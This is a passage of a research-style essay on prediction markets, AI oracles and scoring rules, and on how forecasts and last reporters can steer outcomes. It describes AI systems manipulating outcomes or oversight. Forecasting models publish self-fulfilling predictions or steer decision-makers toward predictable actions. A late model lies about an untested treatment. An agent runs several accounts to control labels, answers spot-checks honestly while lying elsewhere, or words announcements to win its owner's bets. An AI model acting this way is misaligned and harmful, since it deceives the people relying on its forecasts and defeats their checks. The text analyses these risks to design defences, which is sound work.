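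Hiding one answer doesn't help much if people can get a similar one elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn organisers not to ask another oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the original oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. If many AI models forecast the same event, an organiser might have to hide all their forecasts to get an outcome that none of them had influenced.

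Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate its readers with a long message. It wouldn't protect the bank, because "it will fail" and "it will survive" are the answers a score-maximising forecaster would give anyway. They consider an oracle least suitable for questions where its answer can make an unlikely event likely.

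### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

The forecast in the bank example has an unusually strong effect, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that much weaker effects can also distort forecasts. A forecast is a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, as 0.5 does for the bank. The paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one fixed point where a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

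Suppose the bank's real probability of failure is 0.24 + 0.2p, so that the forecast has only a quarter of its earlier effect. The fixed point is 0.30, but the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is about 0.23, which produces a real probability of 0.29. For yes/no questions under the Brier loss, Oesterheld and colleagues' limit on this error is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the best-scoring forecast, f(p) is the probability it produces, and L is the most that the real probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. In this example L is 0.2 and the error is as large as the limit allows, at 0.053. The limit shrinks as the forecast approaches 0.5 because a small change there does little to make the event more predictable.

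For yes/no questions, an organiser who knows L can design a proper scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. For questions with three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

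An accurate forecast may still be harmful. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. If the forecaster publishes 0.9, depositors panic and the bank has a 90% chance of failing, while if it publishes 0.1, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. Both forecasts are honest and have the same expected Brier loss of 0.09, so a very small outside interest can determine which one the forecaster publishes.

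*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. Chan's model also includes audits and a simple class of scoring rules that removes this reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training an AI system to treat the event's probability as fixed during each training step and adjust only its forecast. If the system starts by publishing 0.3 in the first bank example, the failure rate is 0.34, and the system moves its forecast there. That produces a rate of 0.372, and the forecasts gradually approach 0.5. Ordinary training on observed outcomes can work roughly this way. Reinforcement learning that rewards the full consequences of each published forecast would instead favour 0 or 1. A developer could also bring the problem back by training many models and keeping the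 one with the best score.

Large crowds give more reason for optimism, because prices in Oesterheld and colleagues' market model end up close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price. This result doesn't cover a last mover who can set the published price alone.

### When a forecast chooses the action

A decision-maker can instead ask forecasters to predict the result of every available action, then use their final forecasts to choose one. This is called a decision market. Hanson proposed cancelling all bets on actions not taken, as in the mask-mandate markets described earlier, but this gives forecasters a reason to lie.

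Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind. She earns nothing, because the company cancels the solar bets and she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn 2/9 for her accurate solar forecast, and nobody tests her claim about wind. The company has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

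Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably make honesty the best policy for a single forecaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example of two actions with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. An honest forecaster expects a log score of −0.69. A forecaster who falsely claims that the better action has only a 20% chance gets the worse action chosen and expects −0.56, because the worse action's result is easier to predict.

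Chen and colleagues solve the problem with randomness. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. If the company follows the market 95% of the time and takes the other action 5% of the time, a score for the less likely action counts 20 times as much. The expert still expects to gain 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, whichever action the market favours. Her false claim about wind now lowers her expected score by 0.32, so the lie would give her an overall expected loss of about 0.10.

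The company must be willing to take the action that looks worse. This is reasonable for two similar investments, but few people would accept even a small chance of approving a drug they expect to kill patients. If the company secretly ignores the random draw whenever it dislikes the result, the expert's incentive to lie returns.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts for forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences. Their scores then don't depend on which action the decision-maker takes, so she can always choose the one that looks best. Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert to recommend an action, and show how to align the expert's reward with the decision-maker's preferences. The organiser must know those preferences well enough to build them into the payment.

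### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two AI models for forecasts and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. If a model steers the decision-maker toward a more predictable action, every model's score rises equally, so the improvement cancels out. A model can gain only by being more accurate than the others about the action taken.

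Hudson proves that this works if all the models have access to the true probabilities and the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. In every equilibrium, she takes the action she would prefer if she knew those probabilities, and the models forecast its outcome honestly. With exactly two models, she can average their forecasts instead if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum.

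In Hudson's experiments, small models predicted the results of eight possible actions in a simulated environment. With ordinary training, they became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate across all eight, because their predictions steered the decision-maker toward actions with predictable results. Zero-sum training, in which two forecasts compete, prevented this steering and removed it from models that had already learned it. It worked best when the two forecasts differed slightly.

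Hudson's proofs hold each model's forecasts fixed while the other chooses its own, and don't separately cover a model that reads its rival's report before replying. If both models know the true probabilities, the order in which they report makes no difference. An honest model's expected score is at least as high as its rival's on every action, so neither can expect to gain by lying, even if it reports last.

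A better-informed last mover can profit, though. Suppose two models agree that treatment A has a 50% chance of working. The early model estimates treatment B's chance at 40%, but the late model correctly estimates it at 20%. The decision-maker averages their forecasts.

| Late model's report | Average for A | Average for B | Choice | Late model's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 50%, B 20% | 50% | 30% | A | 0 |
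| False: A 5%, B 20% | 27.5% | 30% | B | 0.092 |

The late model gains by choosing the treatment it understands better, and patients receive the one that is less likely to work. The false forecast about A is never tested. The late model can work out from its rival's report that its forecast for A must be below 10%. If the models reported at the same time, it would have to guess.

Using the most favourable forecast for each treatment would prevent this lie, because A would stay at 50% whatever the late model reported. But if the early model wrongly put B at 60%, the decision-maker would choose B even if the late model correctly reported 20%. The late model would also gain from the mistake. Hudson identifies differences in information as the main unsolved theoretical problem. Using two copies of one model reduces those differences, but the copies may share errors.

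Zero-sum scoring can also improve the original bank forecast if the organiser publishes one model's forecast and keeps its rival's sealed until the outcome is known. The rival can read the published forecast, p, and report f(p), the probability that results from publishing it. The publishing model's expected Brier loss then exceeds its rival's by (p − f(p))². This difference is zero at 0.5 and 0.01 at either 0 or 1, so the model does best by publishing 0.5, the accurate forecast. But at $100 per unit of loss, causing a panic would cost it only $1. In the bank with three fixed points, causing a panic would cost nothing, because 0.9 is also an accurate forecast there.

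### Predicting what a person will believe

Some questions have no observable outcome, so Evan Hubinger proposed training an AI to predict what a person would believe after hearing the relevant arguments. His *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes the following procedure for a yes/no question.

1. A model called the predictor states the probability that the person will give to "yes" at the end.
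2. Another model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. The two models continue until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person states her final belief. The training system scores the predictor by how close its predictions came to that belief, and the adversary by how far each argument moved the predictor's next prediction.

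The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The name comes from a market analogy in which the predictor sets a price and the adversary profits by showing that the price will change.

The adversary speaks after the predictor in each round, but the person moves last because the predictor is scored against her belief. The adversary can still have a last mover's power over her if the procedure stops too early. Suppose the person initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to a drug being safe. The adversary shows her a trial in which patients fell ill, and her belief falls to 0.3. In the next round, it shows her that someone faked the trial data, and her belief rises to 0.8. If the developer had allowed only one argument, the system would have trained the predictor to answer 0.3.

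Hubinger proposes continuing until no further argument would change the prediction much. The result may still be false, because some people find a false argument more convincing than the truth. He suggests letting the adversary question saved copies of itself about its earlier arguments, so that it can earn a reward in a later round by exposing its own lie. He also wants each model to optimize only its score for the current step, since an adversary that planned ahead could release information in tiny pieces to collect more rewards.

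A commenter objects that the proposal requires the person to be able to reach the right answer from the arguments she has read. If she can add only two numbers at a time, checking the sum of a long list takes about as many steps as there are numbers. She could save time by trusting the predictor's answers about parts of the list, but she would then be judging the predictor using its own unchecked answers.

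The predictor can also influence its own score if the person sees its prediction. She may think the drug is probably unsafe, see a prediction that she will end at 0.9, and assume the predictor has information she lacks. If she then says 0.9, the prediction is correct because she copied it. Hubinger recognises that a predictor's output can affect whether it is right, and wants the predictor to behave like a counterfactual oracle.

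*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade claims until the price settles. This removes the human judge from the trading, but the price may settle only because the models share a mistake.

### Acting on the event directly

A trader who can act on an event can help make a forecast come true even if nobody else believes it. An athlete can lose a match on purpose, and a software engineer can delay a product launch. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models a market in which the traders help decide the outcome. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average vote. Each has private information about the honest answer. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

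When Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can profit without using their information. Under the log score, Alice moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8, Bob moves it to 1, and both vote 1. Alice earns 0.470 and Bob earns 0.223. Alice can't take a larger share because Bob, who moves last, could instead vote 0 and move the price to 0.5. With the price at 0.8, this would also earn him 0.223. If Alice had moved the price to 0.9, he would have earned 0.511 by voting 0 and only 0.105 by voting 1.

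When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice does better by trying to predict his honest vote, and the price becomes informative. But if she thinks his honest vote is equally likely to go either way, this happens under the log score only when he has more than an 80% chance of staying out of the market. One AI agent with both accounts and both votes could move the price straight to 1, vote accordingly and collect the 0.693 without having to share it.

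In a simpler case in October 2025, traders bet on which words Coinbase executives would say during the company's earnings call. At the end of the call, chief executive Brian Armstrong said that he had been following the bets and recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". He seems to have meant it as a joke. Anyone who had bet against those words lost, and the result was correct because he had said them. Unlike the price pushes and settlement votes described earlier, this required no trade in an underlying asset and no disputed verdict. An AI agent that writes a company's announcements could do the same if its owner had bet on their wording.

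### Do real AI forecasts change outcomes?

The experiments on oracles and scoring rules don't answer this question. Armstrong and O'Rourke, Oesterheld and colleagues, and Hudson all used simulations in which they chose how forecasts would affect events. Their results show how a forecaster could exploit such an effect, but not how large it is for an AI system in public use. The Manifold experiment comes closer because it suggests people learn from false prices, but it measured market prices, not whether the predicted events became more likely.

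Hudson gives inflation, crime and mortality as areas where forecasts can influence outcomes. Police may respond to a crime forecast by sending more officers to a neighbourhood, where they may deter some offences and record others that they would have missed. Doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts she is almost certain to die. If she then dies, the model's record improves, although nobody knows whether treatment would have saved her.

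A model can benefit from this without deliberately planning to. Hudson notes that developers might select models for their accuracy without checking how they achieved it. A model trained only on historical data could also learn to pursue accuracy in general and then, once in use, learn that its forecasts affect events.

Accuracy statistics alone can't reveal the problem. If a model publishes a 0.9 chance of failure for 1,000 banks like the one with three fixed points, about 900 will fail and its forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. They would look just as good if it published 0.1, because about 100 would fail. Measuring the forecast's effect would require publishing it for some banks chosen at random, withholding it for the rest, and comparing failure rates. Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers would supply this comparison, as long as depositors couldn't get a similar forecast from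 another model.

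## Which rules limit the last mover, and what do they cost?

Most of the remedies described so far, such as average prices for Bitcoin contracts or hidden answers for oracles, fit only one kind of system. Della Penna's 2026 paper offers a more general test, based on keeping each adviser away from the answer that determines her own pay.

Suppose a company plans to replace its main computer system, and several AI agents propose plans and predict how they will turn out. The company should use all this advice to pick a plan, but it should pay each agent according to a label that agent did not help to write. The label could come from hidden tests, records of the finished work or the other agents' reports. A self-resolving market doesn't separate the advice from the label, because its final report is both the public forecast and the label.

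### When does honesty pay?

Four quantities matter in Della Penna's test:

- The honesty margin, g, is how much more an adviser expects to earn from an honest report than from the best false one, if the organiser pays on a reference label she can't influence.
- The outside interest, D, is the most she could gain elsewhere by steering the decision.
- The payment range, L, is the highest possible payment minus the lowest.
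- The leakage, e, is the largest gap in probability between the label actually used and the reference label.

Honesty is her best choice if

g > D + 2Le.

Suppose payments range from $0 to $100, g is $10, D is $2 and e is 0.1. The right-hand side is then $22, so she may do better by lying.

Leakage appears twice in the formula because it can both lower the pay for honesty and raise the pay for lying. In the earlier example, leakage of 0.1 gave "yes" an advantage of 20 cents on a $1 prize, with 10 cents from lower pay for "no" and 10 cents from higher pay for "yes". Della Penna proves that no smaller allowance would cover every case.

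By the same condition, higher stakes can outweigh an outside interest only if g exceeds 2Le. Multiplying every payment increases g and L but leaves D unchanged. With leakage of 0.02, g exceeds 2Le by $6, so the organiser could outweigh an outside interest of $30 by paying slightly more than five times as much. With leakage of 0.1, g falls $10 short of 2Le, and paying five times as much widens the shortfall to $50. Higher stakes also fail if D grows with them, as it might for a vendor whose contract depends on the client's budget.

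### How many answers must the organiser audit?

An organiser can reduce leakage by sometimes paying on the reference label itself. If it does this with probability p, leakage falls to (1 − p)e, and honesty is safe when

p > 1 − (g − D)/(2Le).

In units of $100, the example has g = 0.1, D = 0.02, L = 1 and e = 0.1. The organiser must therefore audit more than 1 − 0.08/0.2 = 60% of reports. According to Kota, having UMA's bot settle a question costs about half a cent. If an expert review costs $50, auditing 60% of the answers raises the average cost to about $30 per question.

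A better evaluator can reduce that cost considerably. Halving the leakage to 0.05 would not by itself meet the condition, which requires less than 0.04, but it would lower the audit rate to 20% and the average cost to about $10. The audits must also be unpredictable, because an adviser who can tell when an audit is unlikely will lie only then.

Testing can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but it can't rule out a cleverer report that would produce more. Della Penna suggests getting a firm upper limit from differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single report can change the probability of any label by more than a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.04, the leakage from an adviser's own report is at most 0.038. It also matters where the organiser adds the randomness. If it reverses a quarter of all yes/no labels and pays advisers for matching them, it halves both the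 leakage and the honesty margin. The outside interest stays the same, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

### Large groups weaken a shared label

When a large group is paid on its shared answer, a lie hardly affects the liar's pay, as the earlier example of two hidden facts showed. Della Penna also gives an upper limit on the honesty margin. If k people report on each fact, the limit is the payment range multiplied by the chance that the other k − 1 reports are evenly split. The table below assumes that each person is right 70% of the time.

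The alternative is a leave-one-out label, which pays each adviser for matching the majority of the *other* advisers on the same fact.

| Advisers on each fact | Most the margin can be with a shared label | Margin with a leave-one-out label |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.40 |

With payments of up to $100 and 51 advisers on each fact, the shared label gives an adviser an incentive of at most 14 cents to be honest, while the leave-one-out label gives her about $40. To outweigh an outside interest of $5 under the shared label, the organiser would need payments of up to about $3,500.

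This depends on the other advisers being separate people. If an agent runs 6 of 11 accounts and gives the same arbitrary answer from all six, each of them matches the majority of the other ten accounts about 96% of the time, even though the agent has looked at no evidence. An honest adviser in an honest group of 11 matches only 66% of the time. Della Penna accepts that excluding reports by account name doesn't work when one party controls several accounts.

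### When somebody else writes the label

Excluding Ana's report from her own label also doesn't limit a third party who writes that label. One way to measure leakage is to rerun the evaluator with a randomly chosen stand-in for the adviser's report and compare the labels. Della Penna proves that the result is at most twice the leakage measured against the best possible reference. But if the last mover reports 0.1 whatever Ana says, replacing her report doesn't change the label, so her measured leakage is zero.

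The organiser can see the last mover's influence only by comparing the label with an independent reference. The influence then counts as evaluator bias, and the other advisers can profit by pandering to it. If half the true answers are "yes" and the last mover always says "no", e is 0.5 and 2Le equals the whole payment range. The honesty margin can't exceed that range, so the condition fails however much the organiser pays.

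If the last mover is paid a flat fee, g is zero, so any outside interest breaks the condition. An organiser therefore has to make it harder to become the last mover, reduce how much the last report decides, or give the last mover something to lose.

The table shows how well ten practical rules work against an agent that files most of the reports and against one that uses a second account to profit from the final answer.

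| Rule | Does it stop an agent that files most reports? | Does it stop a second account? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random closing | No | Only if the agent is rarely last | Uncertain closing date |
| One report per verified identity | Yes | Yes, unless the agent has accomplices | Privacy, and no updates |
| Average or median of several reports | No, it can make things worse | Partly | More reference forecasters |
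| Sealed reports | No | No | Less informed reports |
| Parallel markets | No | Only if both accounts are in the same market | Information split between two prices |
| Trusted final forecasters | Yes | Yes, if they are honest | Fees |
| Random checks against the truth | Yes | Yes | Expert time |
| Final forecaster paid on later truth | Partly | Yes, if enough is at stake | Delay |
| Longer settlement window | Only if moving the price is expensive | Same | Harder to hedge |
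| Appeal to people | If somebody notices | If somebody notices | Fees and delay |

### Random closing and verified identities

Random closing works against an agent that waits for the last moment, because the agent may miss the uncertain deadline. *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* (2023) makes this point about last-minute bidders in blockchain auctions. Random closing doesn't work against an agent that keeps filing reports throughout. As calculated earlier, an agent that files nine reports for every honest one is last about 90% of the time.

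Closing at a random time instead of after a random number of reports would help a fast agent even more. If honest reports arrive ten minutes apart and the agent answers each within a second, its report is the latest one about 99.8% of the time.

An organiser could charge for each report. In the two-account scheme, with an opening price of 0.5 and a 5% chance of closing after each report, a net fee of about $3 would cancel the agent's gains at $100 a unit, though an agent with a large outside interest would still pay it. The fee would also take more than a third of the $8.20 that an honest forecaster expects to earn by correctly moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7.

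*Time Is Money* (2026) addresses a similar problem in ordering blockchain transactions, where a participant might submit many entries to a random draw. Its lottery gives larger bids disproportionately better odds, so participants have no reason to split one bid into several small ones. In a report-settled market, however, this rule would give the richest bidder the best chance of setting the answer.

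A more direct solution is to allow each verified person only one report. With 100 verified forecasters in random order, each has a 1% chance of being last. For AI agents, the rule has to verify whoever controls the agent, since one owner can run thousands of them. Verification may deter some informed people, such as an employee who knows about a product's defects but doesn't want to give her name. An owner could also get around the limit by paying other people to submit the agent's reports.

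In the model used by Srinivasan and colleagues, limiting people to one report loses no information. Each forecaster reveals everything she knows the first time, and reading later reports gives her nothing more to add. In practice, a forecaster may read an important article the next day and be unable to correct her report.

### Averages and medians

Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several reference reports to make payments less erratic. Averaging also limits the damage from one false report. Suppose the organiser averages ten reports, nine of them at 0.8 and one from a manipulator at 0.2. The average is 0.74, and Ana earns $11 for moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8. She would have earned $19 if all ten reports had been 0.8, and lost $64 if the manipulator's report had been the only one.

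A median is better still while manipulators are a minority, because a few extreme reports can't move it far. But anyone who files more than half the reports controls it completely. The table is based on the assumption that the organiser chooses its references at random from a large number of reports.

| Manipulator's share of reports | Chance of setting a single reference | Chance of controlling the median of 11 |
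|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.97% |

A median is therefore useful only if there is a limit on how often one party can report. Otherwise, an agent that submits a large share of the reports will almost certainly control the result.

Using a median can also slightly distort honest reports. Suppose Ana believes 0.8 and thinks each of three references has a 75% chance of being 0.9 and a 25% chance of being 0.5. She expects their average to be 0.8, which matches her belief. But if the three vary independently, she expects their median to be about 0.84, so she should report 0.84.

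### Sealed reports and parallel markets

A last mover cannot react to other participants' reports while those reports are sealed. *SoK* (2019), a survey of attacks that exploit other users' pending blockchain transactions, lists a sealing method called commit/reveal. Each participant first publishes a coded fingerprint of her answer, which fixes the answer without disclosing it. She publishes the answer itself after everyone has committed.

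A manipulator that wants "no" whatever the others say doesn't need to see their reports. It can also submit "yes" from one account and "no" from another, then reveal only the more useful answer. Requiring a deposit that is forfeited if an answer isn't revealed makes this more expensive, but a manipulator with a large outside interest in the result may gain more than it loses.

Sealing also brings back the temptation to hedge described earlier, because the final forecaster can't read the other reports.

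Parallel markets keep some of the benefit of open reports. Srinivasan and colleagues describe running two separate markets on the same question and scoring the forecasters in each against the final report in the other. The organiser can then score the last forecaster in a market this way instead of paying her a flat fee. If she believes the probability is 0.8 and expects the other market to close there, lowering her own market from 0.8 to 0.2 costs her an expected $83, the same as if the truth settled the market.

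An agent with an account in each market can still profit, because the second account's final report determines what the first one earns. If the organiser assigns accounts at random, two accounts will be in different markets about half the time. The agent could open more accounts to make sure it has one in each market.

Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market because with two markets, each price reflects only half the information. Suppose 42 forecasters each hold an independent clue that is right 60% of the time. A single market that pools all their clues favours the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a market with 21 forecasters. The organiser can recover most of this loss by combining the two closing prices to make its decision and using them separately to calculate payments. Della Penna recommends this separation of decision and payment.

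### Trusted forecasters and random checks

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser put a group of people it trusts at the end of the market. Other participants then can't win the last position by reporting repeatedly or using extra accounts. At $50 a person, this costs $1,050 per question if 21 people are enough and $11,150 if the evidence is so weak that the market needs 223. The organiser also has to keep these people from trading on the question and from taking bribes, which is easier if nobody else knows who they are.

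Random checks by trusted people may be cheaper. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students grading each other's essays. Peer prediction can fail because students can agree without reading the essays, by basing their grades on length or spelling. The paper proves that no scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, unless the organiser knows in advance how those reports should be related.

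Its alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a random share of the essays, reward students for agreeing with the assistant on those, and give a fixed reward for the rest. Students then do best by grading honestly, whatever the others do. For the peer-prediction schemes the proof covers, this takes no more checking than combining random checks with peer prediction.

Suppose students grade essays as pass or fail. Careful reading gives the right grade 80% of the time and takes effort worth 60 cents to the student, while judging by length gives the right grade 50% of the time. If the prize for matching the assistant is $10, careful reading adds $3 to the expected prize on a checked essay. The organiser must therefore check 20% of essays to make up for the 60 cents of effort.

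If the organiser replaces the fixed payment with $2 for matching another student, students who all grade by length always match and earn the full $2, while honest graders match only 68% of the time. The organiser must then check at least 34% of essays for honest grading to pay better, and 40% for a student to read carefully when everyone else grades by length. The checks must be this frequent because rewarding agreement gives students a reason to keep following the others.

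This method resists both attacks well because no participant's pay depends on another's report. Extra accounts can't make one another look correct. With a 20% check and a $10 prize, a careful grader expects to lose only $1.20 by reversing her grade, but raising the prize works here because she can't influence the checker. A prize of about $830 would outweigh an outside interest of $100.

The proof assumes that the trusted graders are unbiased, though they may make random mistakes. It also treats rewards as free, which suits grades or points better than money. Gao and colleagues report that a version of the system worked well over three years in a large class. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing peer-prediction schemes by how much random checking each can replace.

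An organiser could mix questions that nobody can check with similar ones that have known answers. Participants must not be able to tell the two kinds apart. A capable AI agent might recognise the checkable questions, answer them honestly and lie on the rest.

### Making the last forecaster wait for the truth

When the true answer to a question will arrive too late for every forecaster to wait for it, the organiser can pay most of them immediately, based on the final report, and pay only the final forecaster once the truth is known. The final forecaster then has a reason to be honest even if she knows she is last.

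How the organiser pays the last reporter matters if an agent has a second account. Suppose an agent with no information uses its first account to raise the price from 0.5 to 0.8, and its second account reports last. If the organiser pays the second account for *improving* the forecast, as a market scoring rule does, the agent can use it to repeat 0.8. The second account then earns nothing whatever the outcome, and the first account keeps a $19 profit.

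The organiser should instead apply the log score to the final report itself. Repeating 0.8 then costs the second account an expected $22 compared with honestly reporting 0.5, slightly more than the first account gains. Reporting 0.99 would earn the first account $46 and cost the second $161. The margin at 0.8 is small and can disappear at other opening prices, so the organiser should pay the final forecaster at several times the usual rate.

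A long delay weakens this incentive. At 5% annual interest, an expected loss of $83 in ten years is worth about $51 today, and less if the agent's owner might close the company before then. A deposit would at least ensure there is money to collect.

### Longer settlement windows

Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average removed most signs of manipulation from its five-minute Bitcoin contract. According to Dai and colleagues, the exchange company CME Group similarly settles its hourly contracts on an average over the last 30 seconds or minute of trading.

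Many funds value their holdings at a daily exchange rate known as the 4pm fix. After allegations in 2013 that major banks had colluded to rig the fix, its operator extended the calculation window from one minute to five in February 2015. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2018), in *Fixing the Fix?*, found that the longer window halved the effect of adding extreme trades to simulated prices. The effect was below 0.01% of the price with either window. They attribute this to the way the fix samples trades and uses medians. Their simulation tests resistance to extreme trades better than it tests resistance to several large banks acting together.

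The change also made the official rate harder to match. In the largest currencies, a fund that traded during the window to get the 4pm price missed it by two to five times as much as before. People who use betting contracts to offset another risk would face a similar problem.

A longer window without averaging can help the last mover. *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (2025) warns that spreading a blockchain auction over several rounds increases the last bidder's advantage. Averaging prevents this only if holding the price at a wrong level is expensive. On Binance, a manipulator has to keep buying real Bitcoin. In a self-resolving market, an agent that files most of the reports can hold the price at 0.2 for a whole day and may make money from everyone who tries to correct it.

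Dai and colleagues also mention limits on how many contracts one trader can hold. In the earlier share-price example, moving the closing price cost $5,000 and each winning bet paid $1, so a limit of 5,000 bets would have removed the profit. A second account with another 5,000 bets would have restored it.

### Appeal to people

An appeal can correct a false answer if somebody notices it, can afford to challenge it and reaches judges with no stake in the result. Wen and colleagues counted $972 million of trading in disputed Polymarket markets. A vote by UMA's token holders adds at least two days. Voters can gain an advantage by buying more tokens, but not by opening extra accounts.

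People who hear appeals become the new last movers. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* argues that traders can exploit human discretion after placing their bets. It notes that Polymarket can "clarify" a contract's rules until the final decision, and that some traders specialise in betting on how disputes will end. The Strategy and Iran disputes support this concern.

A paid panel drawn at random from people without bets would avoid some of these problems, but it would be expensive as a routine check. Under Kota's suggestion of paying out automatically only when three AI models confidently agree, people would have to review 53% of questions. At $50 a review, that averages $26.50 for every question on the platform. Reviewing only when someone appeals is cheaper, but small markets may have nobody with enough money at stake to appeal.

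Appeals also depend on people being able to find out the answer. If the question is what would have happened without a mask mandate, a panel can catch faulty reasoning or invented evidence, but its verdict is still only an opinion. For such questions, an organiser could verify forecasters' identities and take the median of several trusted forecasts. If each of 11 forecasters independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, there is a 0.03% chance that most of them are. But if all 11 rely on the same AI model for their research, bias in that model could compromise most of them at once.
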